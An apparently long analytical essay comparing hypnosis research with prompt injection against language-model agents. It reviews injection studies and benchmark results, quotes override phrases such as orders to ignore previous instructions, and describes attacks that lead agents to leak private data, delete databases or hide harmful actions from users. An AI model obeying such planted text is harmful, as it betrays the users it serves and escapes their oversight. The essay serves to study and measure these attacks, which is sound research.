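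Later experimenters looked for better tasks. In 1972, William Coe's group published an attempt to separate the factors that influence antisocial conduct under hypnosis. In 1975, Eugene Levitt's group asked susceptible subjects and simulators to cut up an American flag and mutilate a Bible. A quarter of Levitt's subjects refused at least one task. Some refusals are useful, because if everyone complies, the experiment can't show whether hypnosis increases compliance. Cutting up a flag or a Bible also remains offensive even when the experimenter guarantees that nobody will get hurt. But Levitt's group drew no conclusion about whether hypnosis can coerce. Heap, who lists theft, slander and dealing in heroin among the other tasks of those decades, does not think these were very good experiments. He reports that simulators were as likely to comply as hypnotised subjects.

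Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which involved no hypnosis, show how strongly the setting alone can influence people. Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Between 30% and 66% of volunteers, depending on the version, continued to the most severe shock. Forty psychiatrists had guessed that about one in a thousand would.

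The best evidence on the other side is a single case. Milton Kline reported in 1958 that a volunteer, a lawyer, had repeatedly committed a real offence under hypnosis by exposing himself in what looked like a public place. The police had secretly helped to keep the public away. Five hypnotists took part. One could not get him to do it and withdrew, and the only one who succeeded by asking directly already had a relationship with him. Orne found the case striking, but nobody had tested whether the lawyer would have done it without hypnosis. The lawyer also had his own reason to cooperate, since he had volunteered out of interest in the legal side of hypnosis.

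Criminal cases might be better evidence than laboratory experiments, because the hypnotists in them had real motives. Orne reviewed the legal cases and found none in which hypnosis had led to a crime without a long and intense relationship between the hypnotist and the subject. In each case, the relationship could explain what happened. This is fairly good evidence that a stranger can't use hypnosis to take control of someone in an afternoon, but weaker evidence about whether hypnosis contributed to the crimes alongside the relationship.

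### Positions that no result could refute

The dispute lasted so long partly because both positions, as Orne pointed out, fit any result. W. R. Wells, who believed that hypnosis could compel anyone, said that a subject who refused had not been hypnotised deeply enough. Milton Erickson, who believed the opposite, could say that a subject who complied must have wanted to do it already.

Experiments on whether hypnotized subjects could resist suggestions were also inconclusive. In the 1920s, Young let subjects choose in advance one suggestion to try to resist, and they resisted it even in deep hypnosis. When Wells repeated the experiment in 1940, his subjects could not resist. Orne thought the results probably differed because each experimenter had conveyed to his subjects what he expected to find.

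Orne thought that hypnosis can make an act somewhat easier, much as a drink or a group of friends can. A person who has had one drink may do something foolish mostly because they can now use "I was drunk" as an excuse, and "I was hypnotised" can serve the same purpose. The effect is largest when someone is already undecided, because a very slight shift can then completely change what they do. Orne gives the example of a kitchen worker at a boys' camp who interrupted the Sunday service, at a hypnotist's suggestion, to tell the pompous director that his moustache looked atrocious. The worker probably needed little hypnosis to do this.

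This is a plausible account, though Orne supported it mainly with comparisons and cases. In a later experiment relevant to it, reported in *Oxytocin Enhances Social Persuasion during Hypnosis*, Bryant and Hung (2013) gave 28 highly hypnotisable men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, or a placebo. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew which spray each man received. The experimenters then hypnotised the men and suggested that they would feel an urge to swear, sing and, later, get up and dance.

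Of the men who had received oxytocin, 80% swore and 67% danced, compared with 39% and 23% of the placebo group. Rates of singing were similar (67% and 69%). If the effect is real, how far someone goes under hypnosis depends on something that varies by degrees and involves how they relate to other people. But the sample is very small, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three behaviours. The men's ratings of how much they trusted the hypnotist did not change. Bryant and Hung had no group that received the suggestions without hypnosis, so oxytocin might have made the men easier to persuade in general. They acknowledge that swearing in a laboratory is very different from committing a crime.

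### Four modern explanations

Modern theories are mostly about why hypnotic responses feel involuntary. Theorists used to divide into "state" and "non-state" camps over whether hypnosis was an altered condition of the mind, but most now hold more specific views.

**Dissociation.** Ernest Hilgard, a psychologist at Stanford, proposed in the 1970s that hypnosis separates the systems that control behaviour, so that part of the mind can act or perceive without the person's awareness. His best evidence came from experiments in which hypnotised subjects held a hand in ice water after a suggestion that it would not hurt. They reported little pain. Hilgard then told them that a hidden part of them, which he called the "hidden observer", might know more, and asked to speak to it. Some subjects then reported much more pain, as if part of the mind had been feeling it all along.

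Nicholas Spanos and Erin Hewitt replied in 1980 by changing the instructions. Subjects reported more hidden pain when told that their hidden part would be more aware of it, and less when told that it would be less aware. The hidden observer therefore seems to be another response to suggestion, so its reports are poor evidence of what the rest of the mind is doing. Their result does not show that the original pain relief was fake.

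**Social and cognitive explanations.** Theodore Barber argued from the 1960s that responses to hypnotic suggestion could be explained without a special state. He skipped the hypnotic induction and told people to try hard and imagine vividly, adding that others had found the tasks easy. They responded to suggestions about as well as hypnotised people did. But Barber's instructions made it awkward to report a failure, which weakens this evidence. In 1967 Kenneth Bowers found that people given such instructions reported less vivid hallucinations when asked to be honest.

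Spanos developed the idea further, arguing that hypnotised people are trying to respond as a good subject would and come to interpret their own actions as involuntary. He trained people who had scored low on tests of hypnotisability to adopt the right attitude and imagine along with the suggestions, and many of them then scored high. Critics who tried the training got smaller gains and suspected that some of the trainees were only complying.

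Going along with the experimenter cannot be the whole explanation of hypnosis, however. In 1989 Irving Kirsch and colleagues left subjects apparently alone with recorded suggestions while secretly watching them. Subjects who were only pretending to be hypnotised largely stopped performing when they thought nobody could see them, while the hypnotised subjects carried on. In *Hypnotic suggestion versus sensory modulation of bodily awareness*, Apelian, Terhune and De Vignemont (2023) suggested to 51 people that their right index finger was growing longer. Afterwards the participants judged the finger to be longer and pointed differently when they reached for a line with the hand hidden in a box. A well-known illusion that works by vibrating a tendon in the arm changed only their judgement of length. A participant who wanted to please the experimenter would find it easier to exaggerate a length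 than to work out how a longer finger should change their aim.

Kirsch's own theory, response expectancy, is that people respond because they expect to. If you expect your arm to rise by itself, the expectation helps to produce both the movement and the feeling that you did not cause it, much as a placebo can relieve pain. Kirsch and Cynthia Wickless tested this in 1989 by changing people's expectations instead of just asking about them. They suggested to subjects that they would see a colour, and secretly added a faint tint to the light. The subjects concluded that they were good at responding to suggestions, and scored higher on a later test of hypnotisability. In 2006, Grant Benham and colleagues found that expectations explained only part of the difference between people who respond strongly and people who don't, so some ability seems to be involved too.

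In 2007, Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner proposed the **cold control** theory, in which a hypnotised person intends an action and carries it out in the ordinary way but is not aware of intending it. The word "cold" is a play on "HOTs", the higher-order thoughts by which people are aware of their own mental states. On this theory, hypnosis changes what people know about their intentions but not their control over their actions. In support, Peter Lush, Peter Naish and Dienes reported in 2016 that highly hypnotisable people, asked when they had first intended to move a finger, gave later times than less hypnotisable people did. This is what one would expect if they have less access to their intentions. But the finding is a correlation, and people's judgements of when they intended something are easy to bias. Suggestions to see something that isn't there are also harder for the theory to explain,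 because most people cannot do this convincingly just by intending to.

None of these four theories involves the hypnotist's will replacing the subject's. Hilgard's comes closest, but he places the split inside the subject's own mind. If Dienes and Perner are right, a subject can be in full control of an action and still sincerely say they could not help it. Orne similarly warned in 1962 that a subject might feel completely controlled and still be able to stop if the hypnotist asked for something unacceptable.

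### How much does an induction add?

If hypnosis were a special condition that made people obey, then the procedure that brings it about, called an induction, should make people much more likely to follow suggestions. Researchers can test this by giving the same suggestions with and without an induction.

In four studies published in 1933, Clark Hull compared how people responded to simple suggestions, such as that they were swaying, with and without a hypnotic induction. Subjects responded in 38% less time with an induction, according to the psychologist John Kihlstrom in Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*. This is a real effect, but the induction sped up responses that people also gave without hypnosis.

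In the best-known modern comparison, in 1999, Wayne Braffman and Kirsch measured how people responded to a set of suggestions without an induction and then again with one. Most people who responded strongly in one condition also did so in the other. On average the induction raised scores only modestly, and some people responded less after it.

A comparison like this can overstate the induction's effect, because people who know that hypnosis is coming may hold back during the first round to leave room for improvement, as Harold Zamansky and colleagues found in 1964. It can also understate the effect, because people who volunteer for a hypnosis experiment may drift into something like hypnosis without a formal induction. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the induction's contribution is not well established, and they leave it out of their own theory of how suggestions work.

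*HGSHS-5:G* (Zech, Riegel and colleagues, 2024) quotes Bernheim's most famous remark on hypnosis, "There is no hypnotism, there is only suggestion". The evidence on inductions supports a slightly weaker claim. Inductions have a modest effect, but most of what people do under hypnosis depends on the suggestion and on the person who receives it.

### Are some people a different type?

People vary a lot in how they respond to hypnosis. Bryant and Hung give the usual figures of about 15% of people who are highly hypnotisable, 15% who hardly respond and the rest in between. The trait is fairly stable, and scores taken 25 years apart correlated at 0.71. But the percentages depend on where researchers draw the lines, and they don't show whether highly hypnotisable people are a distinct type or just the top end of a range, as tall people are.

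One way to test for two types is to check whether the scores have two peaks. Early data from the Stanford scale, a standard test of hypnotisability, did. Most later researchers reported a single peak in the middle and assumed that the trait followed a normal distribution (a bell curve).

Zech and colleagues checked that assumption with 2,529 sets of scores from 21 studies that used the Harvard Group Scale or a short version of it. The scores did not follow a normal distribution in any of the studies that used the full test. The share of people who counted as highly suggestible ranged from 17% in one study to 48% in another. In most studies that used the short version, the scores had two peaks because many people scored zero.

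The second peak is not good evidence for two types, however. Zech and colleagues scored people who had taken the full test on the same five tasks, and only 13% got zero, compared with 31% on the short test. The short test was given to different people, many of them surgical patients rather than students, and it allowed less time to get into hypnosis. The five tasks are also very similar. In each one, the subject tries to make a movement, such as pulling their locked fingers apart, after a suggestion that they can't. If an exam had five questions of exactly the same difficulty, students slightly below that level would tend to get all five wrong and students slightly above it would tend to get all five right, so the marks would have two peaks even if ability varied smoothly.

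Taxometric analysis, which the psychologist Paul Meehl developed, avoids this problem by looking at how the tasks relate to one another. Suppose that there really are two types of people, and that within each type, success on one task tells you nothing about success on another. Sort everyone by their score on a third measure and look at people with similar scores. If a share *q* of them belong to the responsive type, then the covariance between the two tasks, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is

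covariance = q(1 − q) × d₁ × d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the two types' average results on each task. At the bottom of the scale almost nobody is of the responsive type, so *q* is near 0 and the covariance is too. The same happens at the top, where *q* is near 1. In between, the types mix and the covariance rises to a peak at q = 0.5. If people differ only by degree, there is no such mixture and no reason to expect a peak of this kind.

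The results conflict. In 1996 Jonathan Oakman and Erik Woody applied the method and found a pattern that suggested distinct types. In 2022 Mikhail Reshetnikov and Devin Terhune used newer versions, which compare the real data with data simulated with and without distinct types, and found that hypnotisability was a matter of degree. The later study is probably the better guide, because without simulated data it is hard to tell a true peak from one caused by lopsided scores. In 1999 Barber proposed that there are three kinds of highly responsive people, who reach similar scores by different routes. That could be true even if the scores form a smooth range.

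All of these studies compare people with one another, so they cannot show whether a single person's response builds gradually or is all or nothing. Repeated trials on one person might show this, but people remember the previous attempt and soon work out what the experimenter wants.

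## How far does the comparison with hypnosis hold for language models?

People have meant several different things by comparing language models with hypnotised subjects. In *Unmasking hypnotized AI*, published by IBM in August 2023, the company's chief architect of threat intelligence, Chenta Lee, described "hypnotising" five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by typing the rules of a game into the chat. Under the rules, the model had to give the opposite of the right answer, never mention the game and never let anyone leave it. ChatGPT then gave bad security advice, such as telling a ransomware victim to pay the ransom. Lee also nested games inside one another. The more layers there were, the more likely a model was to keep playing after the tester had left the last game.

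The rules were plain instructions from the chatbot's user, with no trance or hidden text, and the models followed them. Axios' *IBM researchers easily trick ChatGPT into hacking* (2023) reports Lee's view that an attacker needs to know only English and a little about how developers train the models. IBM also charted the models' "hypnotizability". GPT-4 could follow more elaborate games than GPT-3.5, but was also more likely to warn users about unsafe code. The chart therefore partly measured how well a model understands instructions, which hypnotisability scales for people do not measure.

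*From ASR to ASP* (2025) tested hypnosis literally, putting a relaxation and counting script, much like a hypnotist's, before harmful requests to 14 open models. Its main results average this script with two other attack wordings, so they do not show whether the script helped. Boix-Adsera and Tessler use "model hypnosis" differently, to mean combining many weak cues in one prompt.

### Three parallels

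*Automatic minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2025) makes the fullest argument for the comparison. It holds that hypnotised people and language models both respond automatically, monitor themselves poorly and depend heavily on the immediate context, and that hypnotic suggestion and prompt injection both exploit these traits. The paper calls the parallels functional, meaning that hypnotised people and models behave alike although brains and models are built differently. Functional parallels don't settle whether the same kind of process produces the behaviour in both.

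Riva and colleagues' evidence for automatic response includes the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. People read the word automatically, which interferes with naming the ink colour, and the interference is greater under hypnosis. They explain this with Norman and Shallice's theory of attention, in which one system settles routine competition between habits and a supervisory system steps in when a situation is new or difficult. They argue that hypnosis weakens the supervisory system and that language models lack one altogether.

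But the Stroop finding compares two conditions, and a model has only one, because it computes each token in the same way whether it is summarising a page, refusing a request or uploading passwords. This shared process therefore cannot explain why one injection works and another fails. Riva and colleagues also rely on cold control theory, which fits their argument badly because under that theory a hypnotised person still controls the action.

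The argument that hypnosis and prompt injection both involve weak monitoring is more specific to injection. Riva and colleagues report that hypnosis lowers activity in a brain region that helps detect conflicts, though some highly hypnotisable people show more activity there. They argue that injections succeed because a model has no supervisory layer to separate legitimate instructions from the rest of its input. If so, we might expect injections to fail mainly when something like a supervisor catches them.

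In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how injections fail. They gave agents long tasks that involved reading many files, messages and web pages, planted the same text in different places, and checked whether the agent had read it. When an attack on a GPT-5.4 agent failed, the agent openly rejected the planted text 33% of the time and ignored it the other 67%. The older GPT-4o rejected it in under 1% of failures and ignored it in 81%. In the rest, it tried to carry out the attack but failed. An agent may recognise an attack without mentioning it, so these figures don't rule out a silent monitor. Still, in most failures the agent seems to have treated the planted text like most other text on a page, which it reads without acting on.

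The closest parallel is dependence on context. Just as a suggestion can outweigh what a hypnotised person knows, a planted sentence can outweigh what developers trained a model to do. The sentence's position also matters. GPT-4o followed the planted text 51% of the time when it came at the end of a document or message and 40% when it came at the start. However, hypnosis supposedly makes people more dependent on context than they ordinarily are, while a model's output always depends on everything in its context.

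Delayed suggestions show how similar behaviour can have different causes. A hypnotist can tell someone to respond later to a cue. In one of IBM's scenarios, an attacker gives a bank's chatbot a hidden command, then returns later with a code word that makes it print other customers' transactions. The code word works because the command is still in the conversation. Starting a new conversation for each customer would remove the command, but nobody can delete a suggestion from a person's memory that way.

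Riva and colleagues describe injection in terms that suit both accounts. They write that it makes malicious text "the dominant directive", which sounds like a takeover. But they also write that models combine weighted cues and are suggestible by degrees, which sounds like influence. The ambiguity comes partly from the old dispute over hypnosis itself. Riva and colleagues take one side by treating hypnosis as a condition in which oversight fails, whereas the experiments on inductions suggest that most of the effect comes from ordinary suggestion. If so, the comparison with hypnosis is a reason to favour the influence account, though only a weak one.

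### The rival comparison with social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares injection with social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving away secrets or access. It reports that early attacks could just state a command on a web page, but the most effective real-world attacks now resemble social engineering. One example is an email that looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It lists some ordinary tasks and says that the reader's AI assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, this attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on a new-employee process. That request probably helped the attack, since looking up employee details was close to what the user wanted.

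OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie and some of the lies will succeed, so the company limits what the worker can give away. This comparison favours the influence account, because a worker who believes a false story is still working for the company, even though they have made a mistake.

Ye and colleagues tested jailbreaks that added forged reasoning, written to resemble the model's own, to harmful requests in a chat. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, although a better story should work better if injection works by persuasion. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the style of the model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. These results suggest that impersonation can matter more than persuasion, though an email to an agent might depend more on its story. Con artists impersonate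 people too, so the comparison still holds in a narrower form.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected to an earlier version of the comparison, which OpenAI made about its Atlas browser. It argues that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, which training can help people resist. Injection instead exploits a technical flaw, because a model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from an attacker's. A clerk who falls for a forged letter from the boss still knows what a letter is and who is entitled to give orders, but a model may not distinguish orders from documents.

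This is a good objection, but the flaw it describes is a matter of degree. The GPT-5.4 agent in Guo and colleagues' tests followed the same planted request 2.6 times as often from a project's documentation as from a code or data file. So it did treat documents differently, in a way that a new employee might find sensible. The objection also partly supports the hijack account, because an agent that mistook a stranger's words for the user's would obey them as fully as a hijacked agent would, even though it would still, in a sense, be trying to obey its user.

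### What a model makes easier to test

Hypnotised people often report that they had no choice. An agent can also generate this claim, but it does so from the same text that contains the injection. *AttriGuard* warns against asking an agent to explain its own actions, because an agent under attack may produce a false justification. Evidence of a takeover therefore has to come from what the agent does or from measurements of its internal activity.

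Orne's volunteers reached into acid because they trusted the scientist who asked them to. An agent in a test usually has no such person to trust, and researchers can let it finish a destructive action without hurting anyone. Guo and colleagues let agents try to delete a computer's account database inside a disposable container. Orne's problem still arises if something in the input reveals the test, because a model might then treat the task as an exercise.

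A researcher can also restart a model from an identical state thousands of times, whereas a hypnotised person remembers the last attempt. Wu and Lim ran one version of their attack three times on the same 510 cases, and the average probabilities for individual cases correlated almost perfectly between runs (at least 0.998).

### Turning hypnosis controls into tests of agents

These advantages make it possible to borrow the controls that hypnosis researchers developed and run them on a much larger scale.

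| In hypnosis research | With an agent | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators do the tasks without being hypnotised | The user makes the planted request openly, or the page gives the same content as plain information | What planting a command adds |
| Suggestions with and without an induction | The planted request with and without an override phrase, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions | What the phrase adds |
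| Scores on a suggestibility scale | Success rates across many cases and models | Whether susceptibility varies smoothly or falls into types |

Guo and colleagues came close to running the open request. They gave a GPT-5.4 coding agent the same text either in the user's prompt or in a file that the agent would read. The figures below show how often the agent did what the text asked, counting only runs in which it read the text.

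| Requested action | User's prompt | README (documentation) | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every file | 100% | 86% | 30% |
| Write code open to SQL injection | 100% | 79% | 28% |
| Copy the account database | 100% | 17% | 5% |
| Write a discriminatory selection program | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Redefine a command so that it deletes everything | 67% | 0% | 2% |
| Delete the account database | 66% | 0% | 0% |

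The planted text never produced more compliance than the user's open request. For the first four actions it couldn't have, because the agent already complied with the open request every time. Orne and Evans had the same ceiling effect with their simulators. For the last two actions, the planted text could have produced more compliance than the open request, but it produced almost none.

The figures also fit poorly with the simplest hijack formula, which assumes that text in the README switches the agent with a fixed probability *h*, and that the agent then obeys the attacker as readily as it would obey the user. To fit the table, *h* would have to be 0.86 for listing the files, 0.17 for copying the account database and 0 for deleting it. The agent's response evidently depends on what the text asks for, as the influence account predicts. A defender of the hijack account would have to assume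 that *h* falls as the request becomes more outrageous.

Guo and colleagues' comparison was not a full simulator control, because they included the user's prompt only as a reference point, on one model, and kept the attacker's wording where a real user would have asked in their own words. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a similar comparison for models without tools. That comparison uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and data, and adds an unrelated instruction to one part or the other. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction only when it appears in the instruction part.

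The closest thing to the plain-information version is a defence, *AttriGuard*, which reruns an agent's step with commands rewritten as description. "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says someone should send it. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, *AttriGuard* treats this as a sign of an attack and blocks the action. But the rewriting also marks the content as somebody's claim, which could make the agent trust it less. A proper control would state the content as plainly as the rest of the page, and nobody seems to have run one on agents.

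Tests of override phrases have given conflicting results. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, planted requests in 20 scenarios for GPT-4o-mini. A plain request succeeded in 25% of them and one with urgent override language in 60%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). A request announcing that the agent had entered a new mode, probably the closest equivalent of a hypnotic induction, succeeded in 75%. Rashidi compared each wording only with the override version. Comparing the new-mode wording with the plain request, using the same test, gives p of about 0.004, but that is the largest gap among the wordings and the sample is tiny.

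Wu and Lim found the opposite in Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions instead of writing text. The plain request raised the target action's probability by about 0.043 on average, and adding an order to ignore previous instructions cut that increase by 0.032. Some models may have learned in training to treat such phrases as a warning sign, but Wu and Lim did not test the cause. The plain request had some effect in both experiments, so an override phrase is not necessary to influence a model. This does not rule out a takeover, because an ordinary command might also trigger one.

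Language models have only a rough equivalent of a suggestibility scale. Guo and colleagues planted the same text in coding projects for seven agents. It succeeded 0% of the time with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, 12% with GPT-5.4 and 67% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small GPT-5-mini followed the text only 19% of the time, although Riva and colleagues expect smaller models to be more suggestible. Seven agents are too few to show whether models fall into types. Researchers also have to run each case many times to see how much the outcomes vary. Wu and Lim made five calls per case in most of their experiments, but an attack with a 17% chance of success will fail five times in a row about 39% of the time.

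## Do injections shift the odds of an action or flip the decision?

A success rate doesn't show whether injected text barely tipped a decision or settled it completely. Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI built to make decisions inside other software, chooses from a fixed list of actions and returns a probability for each one, so Wu and Lim could tell the two cases apart. An attacker can't make Jev do anything that isn't on the list, but the list may include an action that would harm the user.

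### What planted text did to Jev's probabilities

Wu and Lim adapted their cases from the tests that Zhan, Liang and colleagues introduced in *InjecAgent* (2024). In one original example, a user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and an attacker has posted a "review" that tells the agent to book an appointment. Wu and Lim paired each of 17 user requests with each of 30 harmful requests from attackers, which gave 510 cases. In each case, Jev received the user's request, a record of the actions taken so far and the latest tool result, which held the attacker's text. Jev could then give the user a final answer, run the user's tool again or run the attacker's tool.

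When the tool result was clean, Jev never chose the attacker's action and gave it an average probability close to zero. The plain planted request raised that average by 0.043, but Jev chose the attacker's action in 9 of the 510 cases (1.8%). Results were similar with a longer list of eight actions, where the average rose by 0.038 and Jev chose the attacker's action in 8 cases.

The planted text also made Jev more likely to run the user's tool again, which no attacker had asked for. When Wu and Lim repeated the test with five calls per case, the probability of the safe action fell by 0.084, about twice as much as the probability of the target action rose. Repeating the tool accounted for the rest. In the original test, Jev changed its choice in 17 cases, and in 8 of them it switched to repeating the tool. That may have been sensible, since the planted text had replaced the content the user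 wanted.

Wu and Lim also tried introducing the planted request with a short line that called it "additional", "related" or "directly related" material. "Directly related" produced a higher target probability than "related" for all 30 attacker goals, by 0.0055 on average, and a higher one than the neutral "additional" for 25 of the 30, by 0.003 on average. "Related" did slightly worse than "additional". These shifts are far too small to matter in practice, but the influence account predicts a tiny shift in the same direction for every goal, as happened between "related" and "directly related". The hijack account can explain that pattern only if changing one word also changes the chance of a takeover by a fraction of a percentage point.

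### How gradual shifts become all-or-nothing choices

In their last experiment, Wu and Lim gave a simulated attacker access to Jev's reported probabilities and let it revise the planted text up to 24 times. The best target probability the attacker found rose, on average, from 0.043 to 0.084. Some of those scores were due to luck, so Wu and Lim then tested the final text for each case with five fresh calls and counted a success if Jev chose the target in at least three. Successes rose from 9 cases to 18.

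Success in those five calls clearly depended on the case. Jev never chose the target in 488 cases, chose it once or twice in 4, and chose it at least three times in 18. If every case had had the same 3.5% chance of success on each call, about 83 cases would have had at least one success, and probably none would have had three or more.

Jev's probabilities suggest that this clustering occurs because Jev takes the most probable action instead of drawing one at random. A takeover that happens in only some cases could also produce the clustering, but that explanation is less simple. When the planted text included an order to ignore previous instructions, the target's probability still averaged at least 0.011 over 2,550 calls. Random draws would have picked the target about 27 times, but Jev never picked it. With the plain request, random draws would have picked it about 109 times, and Jev picked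 it 51 times.

Under that rule, even a small shift can reverse the choice when the decision margin is narrow. Wu and Lim measured the margin with the unrevised planted text in place and compared it with the final result.

| Decision margin before revision | Planted text inside a longer tool result | Planted text is most of the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points or less | 12 of 12 succeeded | 1 of 1 succeeded |
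| More than 10 points | 1 of 468 succeeded | 4 of 29 succeeded |

The top row is less impressive than it looks because nine of the 18 successes came from cases in which Jev was already choosing the target before any revision. The margins in those cases were almost certainly negative to begin with. Among the other cases, the attack apparently succeeded in all 4 with small margins and in 5 of the 497 with larger ones. That is still a big difference, but Wu and Lim looked for it only after they had the results.

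In the four successes in the bottom right, the attacker's text made up at least 85% of the tool result, and revising it could raise the target's probability by as much as 38 points. These attacks succeeded even though the margins ranged from 12 to 47 points and Jev had never chosen the target before the revisions. So an attack could succeed because the decision was already close or because the attacker controlled most of the tool result. Both cases are consistent with the influence formula if Jev takes the most probable action.

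Jev was also rarely confident when it chose the attacker's action. In the 18 successful cases, it chose that action in at least 54 calls but reported confidence of 0.7 or higher in only five, all from the same case. Jev's confidence score is somewhat lower than the probability of its top choice, so the other calls weren't necessarily near-ties. Still, a complete switch to the attacker should have made Jev confident, and in most of these calls it seems to have still been considering the alternatives.

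### How far the Jev results go

Fourteen of the 18 successes involved a single attacker goal, emergency dispatch, and the other four all came from one user request. Before the revisions, when the planted request was plain, Jev chose emergency dispatch in 51 of 85 calls and chose none of the other 29 targets in 2,465 calls. Wu and Lim's 95% confidence interval for the final success rate of 3.5% is wide, from 0 to 10%, because the successes all came from either that one goal or that one user request.

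The data can't confirm that Jev was already inclined to send help in an emergency, which would match the influence account's prediction that an injection's success depends on prior inclination. Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, so an action at 0.4% and one at 0.0001% would both appear as zero, although their log-odds are about −5.5 and −13.8. The planted text may have added the same amount to the log-odds of every action, or far more for emergency dispatch.

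These results come from one version of one proprietary system, Jev, and cover only its first decision after it reads the planted text. Unlike Jev, an agent that generates text can write before it acts, and what it writes becomes part of the input for its next step. A small early shift might therefore grow over later steps, which can't be seen in Jev's single choices.

### What an override phrase adds

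Zhan and colleagues ran the original InjecAgent tests on agents that do generate text. The full set of 1,054 cases includes 32 requests to steal data as well as the 30 requests Wu and Lim used. The agents are from 2024 and out of date, but the results are still useful because Zhan and colleagues ran every case with and without a phrase telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions.

The table gives four of their results. "Prompted" agents are general models given written instructions on how to use tools, while "fine-tuned" agents had extra training in tool use. The last column gives the change in log-odds, calculated from the two rates.

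| Agent | Plain request | With override phrase | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 16.7% | 53.5% | +1.7 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 23.6% | 47.0% | +1.1 |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned | 6.6% | 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Claude-2, prompted | 11.4% | 3.4% | −1.3 |

Claude-2 was the only agent in the main results for which the override phrase reduced the attack's success. To find out why, Zhan and colleagues examined failed attacks. Sometimes an agent reported the planted request to the user as ordinary content, such as part of a note about a budget. At other times it described the request as risky and declined. The researchers counted these refusals by searching for words such as "privacy" and "permission". They were more common when the override phrase was present, and Claude-2 gave them especially often. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the phrase strengthens the request but also makes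 the agent more alert to it, and that the second effect was larger in Claude-2. Counting keywords is a crude measure of alertness, but the idea explains how the same phrase could help an attack on one agent and hinder it on another.

The phrase affected Jev in the same direction as Claude-2. It cut the target's average probability by 0.032 and reduced the number of times Jev chose the target from 51 to zero. When Wu and Lim left out emergency dispatch, the average fall shrank to 0.020, which implies that the phrase lowered the target's probability by about 37 percentage points in the emergency cases and about 2 points in the rest.

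But the phrase may have worked the same way in the emergency cases as in the others. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds would lower a probability of 50% to 12%, and one of 2.5% to about 0.3%. These starting values are illustrative, though they are roughly what Wu and Lim's averages imply. Planted text that always shifts the log-odds by the same amount could therefore have a large effect on the probability when a decision is close and almost none otherwise.

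Success rates can even move in the opposite direction from the underlying probabilities. Marking the request as important lowered the target's average probability in Jev by 0.006, but Jev chose the target slightly more often, 56 times instead of 51. The rise is probably noise, but someone who recorded only Jev's choices would have concluded that the label helped the attacker slightly, if at all.

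Like hypnotic inductions, override phrases aren't necessary for a request to work, and how much they add depends on the recipient. Their effect can be larger than the modest effect of an induction, though, since the phrase doubled the success rate against prompted GPT-4. An explicit order to drop all earlier instructions is the kind of text one would most expect to cause a takeover, so its failure with Jev and Claude-2 is a problem for the hijack account. A defender of that account could reply that training taught these models to resist the most obvious trigger but left others in place.

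InjecAgent also contains a result that looks much more like a takeover. The data-stealing requests had two steps, retrieving the user's private data and then emailing it to the attacker. Prompted GPT-4 retrieved the data in 32.7% of cases, and when it did, it emailed the data 97.7% of the time. It therefore completed both steps in 31.9% of cases, compared with the roughly 11% expected if the steps had been independent and equally likely. The fine-tuned agents always sent the data once they had retrieved it.

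An agent that had switched fully to the attacker's task would behave this way, but there are other explanations. The cases that got past the first step were those where the planted text had the strongest effect. By the second step, the agent's input also contained its own earlier action, which made sending the data the natural next move. Claude-2 is the best evidence against a complete switch, because it sent the data only 58% of the time after retrieving it.

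Zhan and colleagues also found that an attack's success depended more on the user's task, which determined where the planted text appeared, than on the attacker's request. They measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For direct harm, it was 0.28 for the user's task and 0.18 for the attacker's request. For data theft, the figures were 0.31 and 0.20. Attacks worked better in places that can hold any kind of writing, such as the text of a tweet, than in narrow ones, such as the name of a calendar event. This slightly favours the hijack account, in which the setting might determine whether a takeover happens and the requested action should matter less. But the request still had an effect, and in Jev the effect was very large.

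### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The largest public test of more recent agents is a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI companies and British and US government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The agents used tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of the material the agent would read, such as an email, and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take.

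In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final reply, so the success rates are lower than they would be for the harmful action alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it well enough in only about half of those. Its success rate of 8.5% was the highest of the 13 models, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest at 0.5%.

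For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This pattern doesn't show that each attempt had a small, fixed chance of working, because different people tried different texts in different scenarios. The same steady growth would appear if each text either always or never worked, as long as participants kept finding working texts at about the same rate. For some models, the success rate also increased, possibly when someone found an effective text and applied it elsewhere.

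Some of the successful attacks were also near-copies of each other, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates from the data. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A large set of successful attacks may therefore be mostly the same attack repeated. Zorz (2026) raises the same problem in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a report on research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack.

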